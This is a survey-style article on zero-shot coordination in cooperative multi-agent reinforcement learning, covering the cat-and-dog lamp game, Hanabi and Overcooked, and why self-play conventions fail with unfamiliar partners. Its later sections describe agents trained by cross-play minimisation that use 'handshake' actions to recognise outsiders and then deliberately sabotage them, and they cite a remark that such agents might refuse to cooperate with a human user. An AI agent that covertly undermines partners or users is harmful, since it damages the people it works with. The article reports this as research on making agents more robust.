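# Zero-shot coordination and the avoidance of partner sabotage in cooperative multi-agent learning

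## Cooperative games and the problem of unfamiliar partners

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of building an artificial agent that plays a cooperative game well with a partner it has never met. It belongs to multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to collect reward. In a fully cooperative game, all agents receive the same reward. The usual way to train such a team is self-play, in which the members learn together and then play together. These teams often score very well together but badly with anyone else, because they have settled on signals that an outsider does not know. Some training methods also produce agents that recognise an outsider and deliberately lower the shared score, which is known as sabotage.

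Unfamiliar partners also have to coordinate outside games. Cars from Waymo, Tesla and Wayve have to share roads although the companies developed them separately, and programmers put agents from different language-model companies to work on the same code. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) gives both examples.

Self-play had already produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an unfamiliar opponent does little harm because the opponent's mistakes cannot leave the agent worse off than it planned for. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small decision trees to show why this does not carry over to cooperation. In the competitive tree, the agent plans for a payoff of 3 and gets 7 when the human errs. In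 the cooperative tree, it plans for 8, assuming the human will choose the best branch, but gets 1, the worst possible payoff, when the human chooses another.

### The cat-and-dog game

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) uses a game small enough to work through by hand. Alice sees a pet, which is either a cat or a dog. Bob has to guess which, but a barrier blocks his view. Alice can turn on a lamp that Bob sees, or leave it off, and neither choice affects the reward. She can also remove the barrier, which subtracts 5 from the reward, or bail out, which ends the game for a reward of 1. If she does not bail out, Bob either names the animal or bails out for a reward of 0.5. A correct guess adds 10 and a wrong one subtracts 10. Both players receive the same total reward.

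| Alice | Bob | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the lamp (on or off) | Guesses right | 10 |
| Uses the lamp (on or off) | Guesses wrong | −10 |
| Uses the lamp (on or off) | Bails | 0.5 |
| Removes the barrier | Guesses right | 5 |
| Removes the barrier | Guesses wrong | −15 |
| Removes the barrier | Bails | −4.5 |
| Bails | No move | 1 |

### The formal model

Researchers write games like this as decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes, or Dec-POMDPs. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, give a recent version of the definition. A Dec-POMDP specifies:

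- the agents, and the actions open to each;
- the possible states of the world, and how likely each is at the start;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of the next state from the present state and everybody's actions;
- an observation function, which determines what each agent sees;
- one reward function for the whole team;
- a horizon, meaning the number of steps in an episode, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

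In the cat-and-dog game, the state includes the pet, which Alice observes. Bob observes the lamp, or the pet once the barrier is gone.

An agent's action-observation history τᵢ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ) is everything it has seen and done so far in the episode. Its policy πᵢ(a | τᵢ) gives the probability of each action after each history, and a joint policy π contains one policy for every seat in the game. A single agent can compress its history into a running estimate of the state, but a team generally cannot, as *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) explains. This is one reason these games are much harder than single-agent ones. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein and colleagues (2002) proved that planning for two or more agents over a finite horizon is NEXP-complete, so no algorithm can solve the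 problem in time polynomial in the size of the game.

A belief is the probability that an agent assigns to each possible course of events, given its own history. It is written B_π(τ | τᵢ) = P(τ | τᵢ, π), where τ is the full record of states and actions, τᵢ is the agent's own history, and π is the policy the agents follow. The same observation can support different beliefs under different policies. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common and Bob sees the lamp on. If Alice lights it only for cats, he should be certain of a cat, and if she lights it only for dogs, he should be certain of a dog. If she tosses a coin, he has learned nothing and should stay at one half. Hu and colleagues make the general point that the value of continuing from a given history is undefined until one specifies the policy that led there.

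The expected return J is the average total reward over an episode, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ. For a two-player game, let J(π, ρ) be the return when the player in Alice's seat comes from joint policy π and the player in Bob's seat from joint policy ρ. The self-play return of π is then J(π, π). If π and ρ come from different training runs, their cross-play return is the average over the two ways of seating them, as Hayler and colleagues define it:

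J_XP(π, ρ) = ½ [J(π, ρ) + J(ρ, π)]

Under policy π, Alice turns the lamp on for a cat and off for a dog, and Bob guesses accordingly. Policy ρ reverses the code. Bob always guesses correctly when both players follow the same policy, so J(π, π) = J(ρ, ρ) = 10, the highest return the game allows. If Alice follows one policy and Bob the other, he always guesses wrong, and the cross-play return is −10. A joint policy in which Alice always removes the barrier and Bob names what he sees earns only 5 in self-play, but it also earns 5 when paired with any independent run that arrived at the same plan.

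Suppose Bob shares Alice's code with probability p and otherwise reads her signal backwards. Signalling with the lamp then earns 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 on average, which beats the certain 5 only if p exceeds 0.75. If Bob is a stranger who is equally likely to hold either code, p is 0.5 and signalling earns 0 on average.

### What the designers may agree on

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, frame the problem as one for the agents' designers. Several designers, working independently, produce agents that must interact in games nobody can specify in advance, and the problem is to find a learning rule they should all use. A learning rule is a function that maps a Dec-POMDP to a joint policy. The designers may choose the rule together, since it refers to no particular game, but they may not agree on a policy for a particular game, such as "lamp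 on means cat". Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe the resulting test. Each designer trains a whole team with the rule and keeps only one agent, and these agents then play one episode together.

The policy stays fixed during that episode, but it takes the whole history as input, so an agent can still respond to its partner's earlier moves.

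Hu and colleagues also assumed that the designers share no labels for actions, observations or states. Two friends who lose each other in New York may both think of the same landmark, but agents in this setting can rely only on the structure of the game. In one example, two players each pull one of ten levers and receive a reward of 1 if they pull the same one. If the levers are identical, a player paired with a stranger can do no better than choose at random, for an expected reward of 0.1. If the reward for matching on one lever is lowered to 0.9, choosing at random among the other nine gives an expected reward of about 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one that both players can single out without a label, so two players who reason this way both choose it and receive 0.9. Self-play would never choose that lever, because a team that trains together can always settle on one with a reward of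 1.

The line between a rule and a policy can blur, because designers who share a program down to its random seed can include an arbitrary choice in the "rule" and coordinate on it. Treutlein and colleagues formalized the no-labels assumption by giving each designer a randomly relabelled copy of the game, and showed that even then an optimal rule can depend on arbitrary tie-breaks. They proposed that designers share only high-level ideas, not code, parameters or seeds, but acknowledged that nobody has a clear test for separating ideas from implementation details.

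Another objection is that the problem forbids agreeing on conventions beforehand, which people do all the time. Hanabi players agree on how to read hints, and strangers in a pickup soccer game agree on who goes in goal, without having trained together. Chirra and colleagues therefore added a variant in which the agents receive a set of conventions in ordinary language. Even without these conventions, language-model agents fit the no-labels assumption poorly, because they read a description of the game in words, and words such as "cat" or "red" have associations that a partner may not share.

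### Ad hoc teamwork

Older research studies a similar problem with a single newcomer. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) challenged the field to build an agent that can join unfamiliar teammates on tasks to which all of them can contribute. In each round of their evaluation, the tester samples a task, draws a team that can perform it to a minimum standard from a pool of potential teammates, and replaces one member at random with the candidate agent. A rival candidate then takes the same place on the same task. After many rounds, the candidate with the higher total score is the better ad hoc teammate for that pool. The candidates know what the pool contains, or at least its limits, but not which teammates they will have in a given round.

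Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, define ad hoc teamwork by three assumptions: the agents have had no chance to coordinate beforehand, the learner cannot change its teammates, and all agents share an objective, though some may also have private aims. They treat zero-shot coordination as the special case in which all agents have identical rewards. Hu and colleagues draw the distinction differently. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent usually learns about its teammates during the interaction, and they can be anybody, while a zero-shot agent needs to do well only with partners whose designers also prepared them to work with strangers.

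The lever game supports treating the two problems separately. If a pool contains self-play agents, each fixed on one of the nine levers that pay 1, the best newcomer picks at random among those levers and earns about 0.11, as Treutlein and colleagues point out; the 0.9 lever would earn it nothing. With partners built for zero-shot coordination, the 0.9 lever is the right choice. The reward function is the same in both cases, so a classification by rewards alone misses how the partner was produced, which affects the right choice.

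### Overcooked

Much of the experimental work uses a kitchen game that Carroll and colleagues adapted from the video game *Overcooked*. Two chefs move around a small grid, where they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery gives both chefs a reward of 20. A chef has six actions: moving in one of four directions, standing still, and "interact", whose effect depends on the tile in front. The original experiments counted reward over 400 timesteps in five layouts. In Cramped Room, the chefs mostly need to avoid bumping into each other. In Forced Coordination, neither can serve a dish alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter works better than carrying them around it. In Coordination Ring, the chefs must navigate a loop between opposite corners, and in Asymmetric Advantages, each chef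 is better placed to do a different task.

Both chefs see the entire kitchen, so neither has to tell the other anything, which makes the game a weaker test of signalling. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) traced most coordination failures between independently trained chefs to unfamiliar states. When a partner takes a slightly different path, the agent ends up in a situation it has never practised. A poor cross-play score in the original Overcooked is therefore weak evidence of clashing conventions. OvercookedV2 restricts what each chef can see and hides the recipe from some of them. It includes a longer kitchen version of the cat-and-dog game and layouts where partners can succeed only by working out a protocol while they play.

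### Hanabi, and two ways to read a hint

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the cooperative card game Hanabi as a benchmark. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, each with three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards and can see their partner's hand but not their own.

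The players take turns giving a hint, discarding a card or playing a card. A hint uses one of the team's eight hint tokens and identifies every card in the partner's hand that has a chosen colour or rank. Discarding a card recovers a token. A play succeeds if the card is the next one in its stack; otherwise, the team loses the card and one of its three lives. Completing a stack also recovers a token. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when each player has had one last turn after the deck runs out. The score is the number of cards on the stacks, at most 25, or zero if the team has lost all its lives. Some researchers let a team that loses all its lives keep its points, as Hu and colleagues did in their 2020 games with human players, so published scores are not always comparable.

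Suppose that on the opening turn Alice tells Bob that one of his cards is green. The rules guarantee that this is true, whatever Alice had in mind, and Hu and colleagues call such information grounded. If Bob sees no green cards in Alice's hand, his card is equally likely to be any of the ten green ones. Only the three 1s are playable, so on the rules alone he has a 30 per cent chance of a successful play. But the two may have a convention that a player names a colour only to point out a playable card. Bob can then infer from the hint that his card is playable, and play it with confidence.

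A convention is a way of acting that works because the whole team uses it, though another would have worked as well. The same hint could equally mean "keep this one, it is our only green 5". If Alice means that and Bob takes it as an instruction to play, the team loses a life and can no longer complete the green stack. In the cat-and-dog game, Bob can learn from the lamp only if he and Alice share a convention, but an open barrier lets him see the animal whatever he believes about Alice.

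As Bard and colleagues observe, once a team has a signal for some situation, a partner can also infer from its absence that the situation has not arisen. Players have good reason to use both signals and their absence, because hints are scarce. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards it needs to play.

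## How self-play creates conventions that mislead other partners

In self-play, both players learn at the same time from the same reward, and each has to adapt to what the other does, so an accidental habit of one player can become a signal for both. *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. Suppose a Hanabi player early in training happens to take action X when the partner holds a playable card, and action Y when the partner does not. Under the rules, neither action reveals whether the card is playable, but a partner who has often seen X in that situation will infer that it is and play it. The team scores a point, which strengthens both the habit of taking X and the habit of playing the card in response.

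X gets credit for the point because the learning rule looks beyond the present move. For a two-player game with alternating turns, Cui and colleagues write the target for the value of an action as

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²V(τₜ₊₂)

Here rₜ is the reward for the action itself, rₜ₊₁ is the reward for the partner's reply, and V is the estimated return from the player's next turn onwards. A pure signal has no immediate reward, so its value comes entirely from the partner's reply and later turns. During training, the reply always comes from a partner that learned alongside the sender, so the reward never depends on whether anyone else would understand the signal.

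### From a chance habit to a code

In the cat-and-dog game, a small chance bias is enough to start this process. Suppose Alice turns the lamp on for 60 per cent of cats and 40 per cent of dogs, and for now always uses the lamp. When it is on, the pet is a cat with probability 0.6. Guessing "cat" then earns Bob 10 × 0.6 − 10 × 0.4 = 2 on average, while bailing earns 0.5, so he learns to guess "cat" when the lamp is on and "dog" when it is off. If the lamp were unrelated to the pet, guessing would earn 0 on average and he would learn to bail. Guessing earns more than bailing when the guess has a probability above 0.525 of being right.

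Once Bob responds this way, Alice has a much stronger reason to be consistent. When she sees a cat, turning the lamp on earns 10 and leaving it off loses 10. She soon turns it on for every cat and no dog, and Bob always guesses correctly. The team now earns 10, more than it could get by removing the barrier or bailing, and neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If Alice had started by turning the lamp on for 40 per cent of cats and 60 per cent of dogs, the same steps would have produced the opposite code.

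Philosophers and mathematicians have studied this process in signalling games, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) describes a version with urns, which can be applied to the lamp example without the options of bailing or removing the barrier. Alice has one urn for cats and one for dogs, each holding an "on" ball and an "off" ball. Bob has one urn for each state of the lamp, each holding a "cat" ball and a "dog" ball. Alice draws from the urn for the pet she sees, and Bob draws from the urn for the lamp state he sees. They put the balls back and, if Bob guessed correctly, each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn they drew from.

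At first they succeed half the time. Suppose their first success comes when Alice sees a cat and turns the lamp on. The next time she sees a cat, she will turn the lamp on with probability 2/3, and Bob will answer a lit lamp with "cat" with probability 2/3. Their overall chance of success has risen only to about 51.4 per cent, but each further success of the same kind makes the next one more likely. In 2009, Argiento, Pemantle, Skyrms and Volkov proved that with two states, two signals and two acts, this process eventually produces a perfect code.

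The proof leaves open which code the players will learn. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) points out that the signals have no meaning at the start, so two opposite codes are possible. If the urns start out equal, each code is as likely as the other. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès proved that with more states and signals, the players can settle on many different codes, including flawed ones that use two signals for one state and a single signal for two others. Repeating the training with a new random seed can therefore produce a different code even when the game and the learning rule stay the same.

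### When opposite codes meet

For *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu and colleagues trained ten independent self-play teams on the cat-and-dog game and paired each run's Alice with every run's Bob. About half the pairs earned 10 and the rest lost 10, so the average was close to 0, less than the 1 Alice could have guaranteed by bailing.

The average improves only if training favours one code. If a share q of runs learns one code and the rest learn its opposite, agents from two randomly chosen runs earn 10(2q − 1)² on average. About 66 per cent of runs must learn the same code for this average to be higher than the score for bailing, and about 85 per cent for it to be higher than the 5 that a team can earn by removing the barrier.

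Conventions can also clash in games where nobody has anything to communicate. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, give an example in which two players simultaneously choose one of three actions. They earn 2 if both choose the first or both choose the second, lose 2 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and earn 1 if either chooses the third. The best self-play teams always use the first action or always use the second, and a large population of such teams averages 0 in cross-play, whereas the third action would have earned 1 with any partner.

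A signal from an unfamiliar partner can do damage either by giving the receiver no information or by leading it to a false conclusion. The table gives the average reward in the cat-and-dog game when Bob has learned one lamp code and meets an Alice he didn't train with, who also uses the lamp.

| Alice's use of the lamp | Bob follows his own code | Bob ignores the lamp and bails |
|---|---|---|
| Same code as Bob | 10 | 0.5 |
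| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0.5 |
| Opposite code | −10 | 0.5 |

If Alice sets the lamp by tossing a coin, Bob loses little by trusting it, since his guesses are right half the time. If she uses the opposite code from his training partner's, he is wrong every time. Her lamp still carries as much information about the pet as it would under a shared code, and Bob would always guess correctly if he knew her policy. He fails because he interprets her action with a belief that fits only his training partner. When the lamp is on, he assigns probability 1 to a cat, but the pet is always a dog. He can't tell from what he sees that her code is different, because his training partner turned the lamp on just as often.

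As in the original Overcooked, a low cross-play score can also come from unfamiliar situations. To isolate this cause, Gessler and colleagues built the Button Game, in which Alice sees the pet and presses one of N buttons, which lights one of 2N bulbs for Bob. Each button controls two bulbs, an even-numbered one for cats and an odd-numbered one for dogs, so Bob can always identify the pet from whether the bulb's number is even or odd. But ten independently trained self-play pairs did well with their own partners and failed with others, because each Bob had learned to respond only to the few bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random achieved a perfect score with everybody, so more varied practice fixes this failure. It would not fix the cat-and-dog game, where practice with both lamp codes would teach Bob only that he cannot trust the lamp.

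### The collapse in Hanabi

In their 2020 work on other-play, Hu and colleagues trained twelve Hanabi agents with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the strongest reinforcement-learning method for the game. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 in self-play but only 2.52 in cross-play. In one badly matched pair, an agent hinted a particular colour to make its partner discard its first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play its second card.

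A mistake like this can do much more harm than wasting a turn. Under the scoring rule in *Off-Belief Learning*, which reprints the SAD scores, a team that loses all three lives gets zero. An average of 2.52 could therefore come from a few high scores among many zeros, rather than from typical scores of two or three. For example, a pair that scored 24 in one game out of ten and lost all its lives in the other nine would average 2.4.

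The size of the collapse depends on how the agents differ. The twelve SAD agents came from four network designs with three random seeds each, so many pairs differed in more than their seed. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, trained ten SAD agents that differed only in seed and measured an average cross-play score of 14.12. Hu and colleagues tested a published self-play agent, which they had selected for its good cross-play, and it scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in seed. The same agent averaged 9.15 with human players from a board game club. That average includes points scored before a team lost all its lives, which happened in 85 per cent of games.

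Yu and colleagues also trained ten agents with each of three self-play methods and tested all 900 combinations for 10,000 games each. For each combination, they measured similarity as how often the new partner would choose the same action as the training partner in the same situation. Cross-play scores rose almost linearly with this similarity, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.91 depending on the method. This fits the account of private conventions. But an agent that merely fails in unfamiliar situations would show the same pattern, so the correlation doesn't show whether misleading signals or lack of practice caused the low scores.

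More recent self-play agents still score much lower with unfamiliar partners. Independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO) is a standard method in which each agent adjusts its own policy from the shared reward. In 2026, Chirra and colleagues tested four IPPO agents, which Forkel and colleagues had trained, on two-player Hanabi. They measured scores of 24.53 in self-play and 15.63 in inter-seed cross-play. The self-play score is slightly higher than SAD's, and the loss with unfamiliar partners is much smaller, but the two experiments are not directly comparable because the SAD agents also differed in design.

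Forkel and colleagues found that the gap widens sharply with more players:

| Players | IPPO self-play | IPPO inter-seed cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 |

In these cross-play games, every player comes from a different training run. A two-player team has one pair of players who need to understand each other, but a five-player team has ten. The whole team shares three lives, so one misreading can lose a life that the other players needed. The figures come from training with a low entropy coefficient, a setting that controls how strongly training encourages random behaviour. Raising it closes most of the gap, so training a team together does not have to cause the collapse.

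### Negative scores in OvercookedV2

In OvercookedV2, unfamiliar partners can do worse than if they had done nothing. Gessler and colleagues trained ten self-play teams on each of six layouts and tested every pairing for 500 episodes. Chirra and colleagues later used the same results as a baseline:

| Layout | Self-play | Inter-seed cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 | −55 |
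| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 | −12 |
| Test-Time Protocol Formation Simple | 145 | −81 |
| Test-Time Protocol Formation Wide | 194 | −30 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 | 36 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 195 | 40 |

The scores can fall below zero because Gessler and colleagues deduct 20 points for each wrong delivery, the same amount that a correct delivery earns. Without the penalty, a chef with all the equipment it needed could ignore its partner, deliver the two possible recipes in turn, and still score on every correct guess. With the penalty, this strategy earns zero on average. In the simple Test-Time layout, a score of −81 corresponds to about four more wrong deliveries than correct ones per episode. Self-play teams in the same kitchen made about seven more correct deliveries than wrong ones.

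In recordings of the games, a chef who can see the recipe signals it to the other, for instance by putting an ingredient on the middle counter. With an unfamiliar partner, this convention breaks down, and the chefs either stop working or repeatedly deliver the wrong soup. Stopping is like Bob bailing when he cannot read the lamp, except that Bob earns half a point and the chef earns nothing. Confidently cooking the wrong soup is like Bob reading the lamp backwards, and every delivery loses points.

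Lack of practice explains only part of these losses. When Gessler and colleagues trained agents from a wider range of starting situations, the gap between self-play and cross-play in the original Forced Coordination kitchen shrank from 61 points to 8. In the simple Test-Time layout, the same training raised the score only from −81 to −55. The two Demo Cook layouts have positive scores even with ordinary self-play. In those layouts, the chef who knows the recipe can show it by putting the right ingredient in the pot. This action is part of the cooking, so its meaning is more natural than that of an object left on a counter.

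Chefs in the Test-Time layouts also get confirmation when a delivery succeeds. A person who got no confirmation would soon suspect a misunderstanding and try the other recipe. A self-play agent has enough memory to do the same, but it has had little reason to learn to, because the signal is reliable once its own team has settled on a code. It has never learned what to do when a familiar signal means something else, so it keeps delivering the wrong soup.

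Self-play maximises J(π, π), the team's return with itself. The return with a stranger, J(π, ρ), does not appear in the objective, so an agent gains nothing by lowering it. The chef who signals and the chef who cooks are both doing what earned points for their own teams, as are Alice and Bob when they use opposite lamp codes. The damage is a by-product of conventions that worked during training, though it can look like sabotage from the outside. Training an agent to harm a stranger deliberately would require an objective that rewards a low score with that stranger.

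## How agents learn to sabotage partners, and what counts as sabotage

Researchers have trained agents to score badly with strangers in order to get varied partners for training and testing an agent that can work with anyone. An agent that has practised with only one lamp code has no reason to find out which code a new partner uses. Cui and colleagues add that a small or uniform pool of test partners gives a misleading measure of how well an agent coordinates.

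The simplest ways to build a pool of partners offer little control over its variety. Programmers can write partners by hand, but this takes expert knowledge of each game. They can also train many teams with different seeds, settings or algorithms, but the teams may all settle on the same convention.

### Different actions, same convention

Another approach is to reward policies for acting differently from each other. Overall action frequencies are a poor measure of this difference. In the cat-and-dog game, if cats and dogs are equally common, two teams with opposite lamp codes have the same action frequencies, yet partners drawn from different teams always fail.

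Comparing the policies' actions in each situation would reveal the opposite codes, but it would also pick up differences that do not matter. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, describe two Overcooked teams that divide the work in the same way but walk different routes. The chefs could swap teams without lowering the score, but a measure based on actions treats them as entirely different. Cui and colleagues make the same point with a humanoid robot, which could satisfy such a measure by wiggling a finger at a different moment in each episode instead of learning a new way to walk.

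Sarkar and colleagues built a game called Blind Bandits to test this. Two players each choose left or right several times, without seeing the other's choices. They earn a reward S if the first player starts with left and the second player ends with left. They earn a reward G only if the first player starts with right, the second ends with right, and every other choice is left. With three choices each, 16 of the 64 sequences earn S and only one earns G. When the researchers trained two policies to differ in their action probabilities, both almost always ended up with S, because earning S leaves four of the six choices free to vary.

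The first policy had learned to earn S. The researchers then trained a second policy with a penalty equal to its score when paired with the first. Any other policy that earns S also earns it with the first policy, so the penalty cancels its reward. A policy that earns G with a copy of itself scores nothing with the first policy, so it keeps its full reward. In ten independent runs, the second policy consistently learned to earn G.

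### Rewarding a low score with another partner

Penalising a policy for scoring well with existing partners is known as cross-play minimisation. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, introduced a version called LIPO. Given an existing policy μ, it trains a new policy π to maximise

J(π, π) − λ J_XP(π, μ)

The weight λ sets how much a low score with μ counts relative to a high score in self-play. Cui and colleagues call μ a repulser because the objective pushes the new policy away from it. When LIPO trains a population, it penalises each policy for its score with the most compatible other member. A policy therefore gains little from being incompatible with some members if it still plays well with another.

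Charakorn and colleagues proved that incompatible policies cannot be similar, and on that basis they use incompatibility to measure variety. In a one-step matrix game and a game where two players have to meet at a landmark, LIPO found more solutions than earlier methods. With four landmarks, a population of four policies found them all. Their later paper, *n-LIPO* (2025), extends the method to larger teams, including teams in the video game StarCraft. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (Rahman and colleagues, 2023) also measures variety by how well teammates score together. Learners trained with these teammates did better with unfamiliar partners, provided those partners were close to optimal.

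Sarkar and colleagues give an argument for the objective that also reveals its weakness. Suppose a designer has a collection D of policies and can use whichever member scores best with a new partner. Adding a policy π to the collection raises the expected score by at least

p(π) × [J(π, π) − max J(π, ρ)]

where the maximum is over the policies ρ already in D, and p(π) is the probability that the new partner plays like π. If that partner does appear, the designer can now earn J(π, π) instead of the best score that the old collection could manage. With other partners, the addition does no harm.

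Cross-play minimisation maximises the difference in brackets but leaves out p(π), which is usually unknown. A policy that ruins the game with everyone except its own partner makes this difference very large. But hardly any real partner behaves this way, so p(π) is close to zero and the policy adds almost nothing to the collection.

Charakorn and colleagues acknowledged on a poster about LIPO that their agents have an incentive to act adversarially towards agents that behave differently, and might refuse to go along with a human user. They still expected such agents to be useful as training partners, since a learner would have to adapt to whatever its current partner was doing.

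### The handshake

A small change to the cat-and-dog game shows how sabotage can arise. Suppose Alice has to set the lamp before she sees the pet, and can then remove the barrier or bail. She can no longer use the lamp to tell Bob anything about the pet, so the best plan is for her to remove the barrier and for Bob to name the animal, and there is no second convention to discover. This plan earns 5 even between independently trained teams.

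Let μ be a team that follows this plan, in which Alice always leaves the lamp off and Bob ignores the lamp. A new team π, trained to score badly with μ, can use the lamp as a password. Its Alice always turns the lamp on and removes the barrier. Its Bob names the right animal if the lamp is on and the wrong one if it is off.

| Alice | Bob | Lamp | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| From π | From π | On | 5 |
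| From μ | From π | Off | −15 |
| From π | From μ | On | 5 |

The cross-play return is the average of −15 and 5, which is −5. The new team therefore scores 5 + 5λ on the objective, compared with 5 − 5λ if it copied μ. Sabotage scores higher for any positive λ, even though the self-play score is the same in both cases. A handshake is an early action, such as setting the lamp, that an agent uses to test whether its partner comes from the same training run.

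Sabotage does not lower the new team's self-play return J(π, π), which depends only on situations that the team reaches with itself. Its Bob never sees an unlit lamp when he plays with his own Alice, so his response to one affects only the cross-play penalty. Once Alice reliably turns the lamp on, training changes that response only in ways that lower the cross-play score.

During training, agents sometimes try actions at random, so a team can fail its own test. Suppose the new Alice leaves the lamp off with probability ε. Each slip turns a reward of 5 into −15, so sabotage lowers the self-play return by 20ε. It also lowers the cross-play return by 10, which adds 10λ to the objective. Sabotage therefore raises the objective overall when ε is less than λ/2. With λ = 0.25, honest play is better only if the team fails its own test in more than one game in eight.

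Sarkar and colleagues describe a handshake in Overcooked in which one chef puts a plate in a strange place. A partner from the same team picks it up, while anyone else keeps fetching onions. If the plate stays where it is, the first chef sabotages the game, for instance by doing nothing for the rest of the episode. The two teams may cook in exactly the same way after the handshake, but their cross-play score is low, so the objective counts them as different.

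Sarkar and colleagues looked for this behaviour in a game called Balance Beam. Two players stand on a line of five positions, and each moves twice, going one or two positions left or right each time. They score best by landing on the same position. Stepping off the line ends the game with a penalty, so no sensible convention includes it. The researchers trained one policy by ordinary self-play, then trained a second to score badly with it. A player stepped off the line in 16 per cent of the cross-play games.

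In this case the handshake lowered the score. The second policy scored 1.616 with itself, while the first had achieved the maximum of 2. The game has only two moves, so a poor first move matters much more than a misplaced plate does in a 400-step game of Overcooked.

### Sabotage without recognition

An agent can also learn to sabotage without recognising its partner. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, give an example in which two players choose once, at the same time, and receive the same reward:

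| | Y plays C | Y plays D | Y plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| X plays A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| X plays B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Two honest teams could play (A, C) and (B, E). Each would earn 1 in self-play, and a mixed pair would earn 0. If the first team replaces C with D, its self-play score drops to 0.9, but its Y player now earns −1 with the other team's X player. The cross-play return, averaged over both seatings, drops from 0 to −0.5. The objective changes from 1 to 0.9 + 0.5λ, so the switch increases the objective if λ is greater than 0.2.

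A player who wanted a high score would never choose D, because it earns less than C whatever X does. Neither player sees anything before choosing, so they cannot use a handshake to recognise strangers. Preventing such recognition would therefore not remove every incentive to sabotage.

Lauffer and colleagues also found sabotage in Overcooked's Cramped Room. Agents trained by cross-play minimisation scored 240 in self-play and 1.25 in cross-play. With an unfamiliar partner, they stood in front of the plate dispenser so that the partner could not finish a dish. Agents trained with rational policy gradient, the researchers' method for preventing sabotage, scored 240 in both tests, so teams can do well in this kitchen without being incompatible with each other.

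### Saboteurs in Hanabi

The most detailed evidence comes from Hanabi, where Cui and colleagues trained agents with a simplified version of LIPO called self-play worst response. An agent played three quarters of its training games with itself, for the normal reward. In the rest, it played with a fixed partner, the repulser, and the researchers reversed the sign of the reward. The partner did not change during a game, so an agent that identified its partner early could use that knowledge for the rest of the game.

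The researchers trained three agents against each of four repulsers. Rank Bot tends to give hints about rank, Color Bot tends to give hints about colour, and Clone Bot learned from records of human games. The fourth was trained with off-belief learning, a method designed to avoid arbitrary conventions.

All the new agents played well with themselves, averaging between 23.8 and 23.9 points, but they averaged 0.01 or less with their repulsers. The low scores could still have come from incompatible conventions rather than sabotage, so Cui and colleagues counted sabotages, meaning plays of a card the agent could tell was unplayable from the information already revealed. For example, a player who learns on the opening turn that a card is a 5 knows it cannot be played yet.

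| Repulser used in training | Sabotages per game with that repulser |
|---|---|
| Rank Bot | 2.36 |
| Color Bot | 1.14 |
| Clone Bot | 2.17 |
| Off-belief learning | 2.04 |

Each sabotage uses up one of the team's three lives, so a game can have at most three. The agents still averaged 1.57 sabotages per game with the repulsers they had not trained against. Off-belief learning agents playing with themselves averaged only 0.057, through mistakes and risky bets, so ordinary error is far too rare to explain the new agents' behaviour.

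The new agents also caused most of the lost lives, an average of 2.67 of the three lost per game. If two honest players misunderstand each other, both should make mistakes that lose lives. Agents trained with ADVERSITY, a method that Cui and colleagues designed to prevent sabotage, fit this expectation. They also scored badly with their repulsers, but they caused only 1.42 of the lost lives, or about half.

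Cui and colleagues also took one saboteur trained against each of the four repulsers and tested it with every repulser and with the other saboteurs. Of the 22 pairs, 19 averaged less than 2 points. The other three averaged about 8 to 10 points: Rank Bot with the saboteur trained against Color Bot, Rank Bot with the saboteur trained against Clone Bot, and those two saboteurs with each other.

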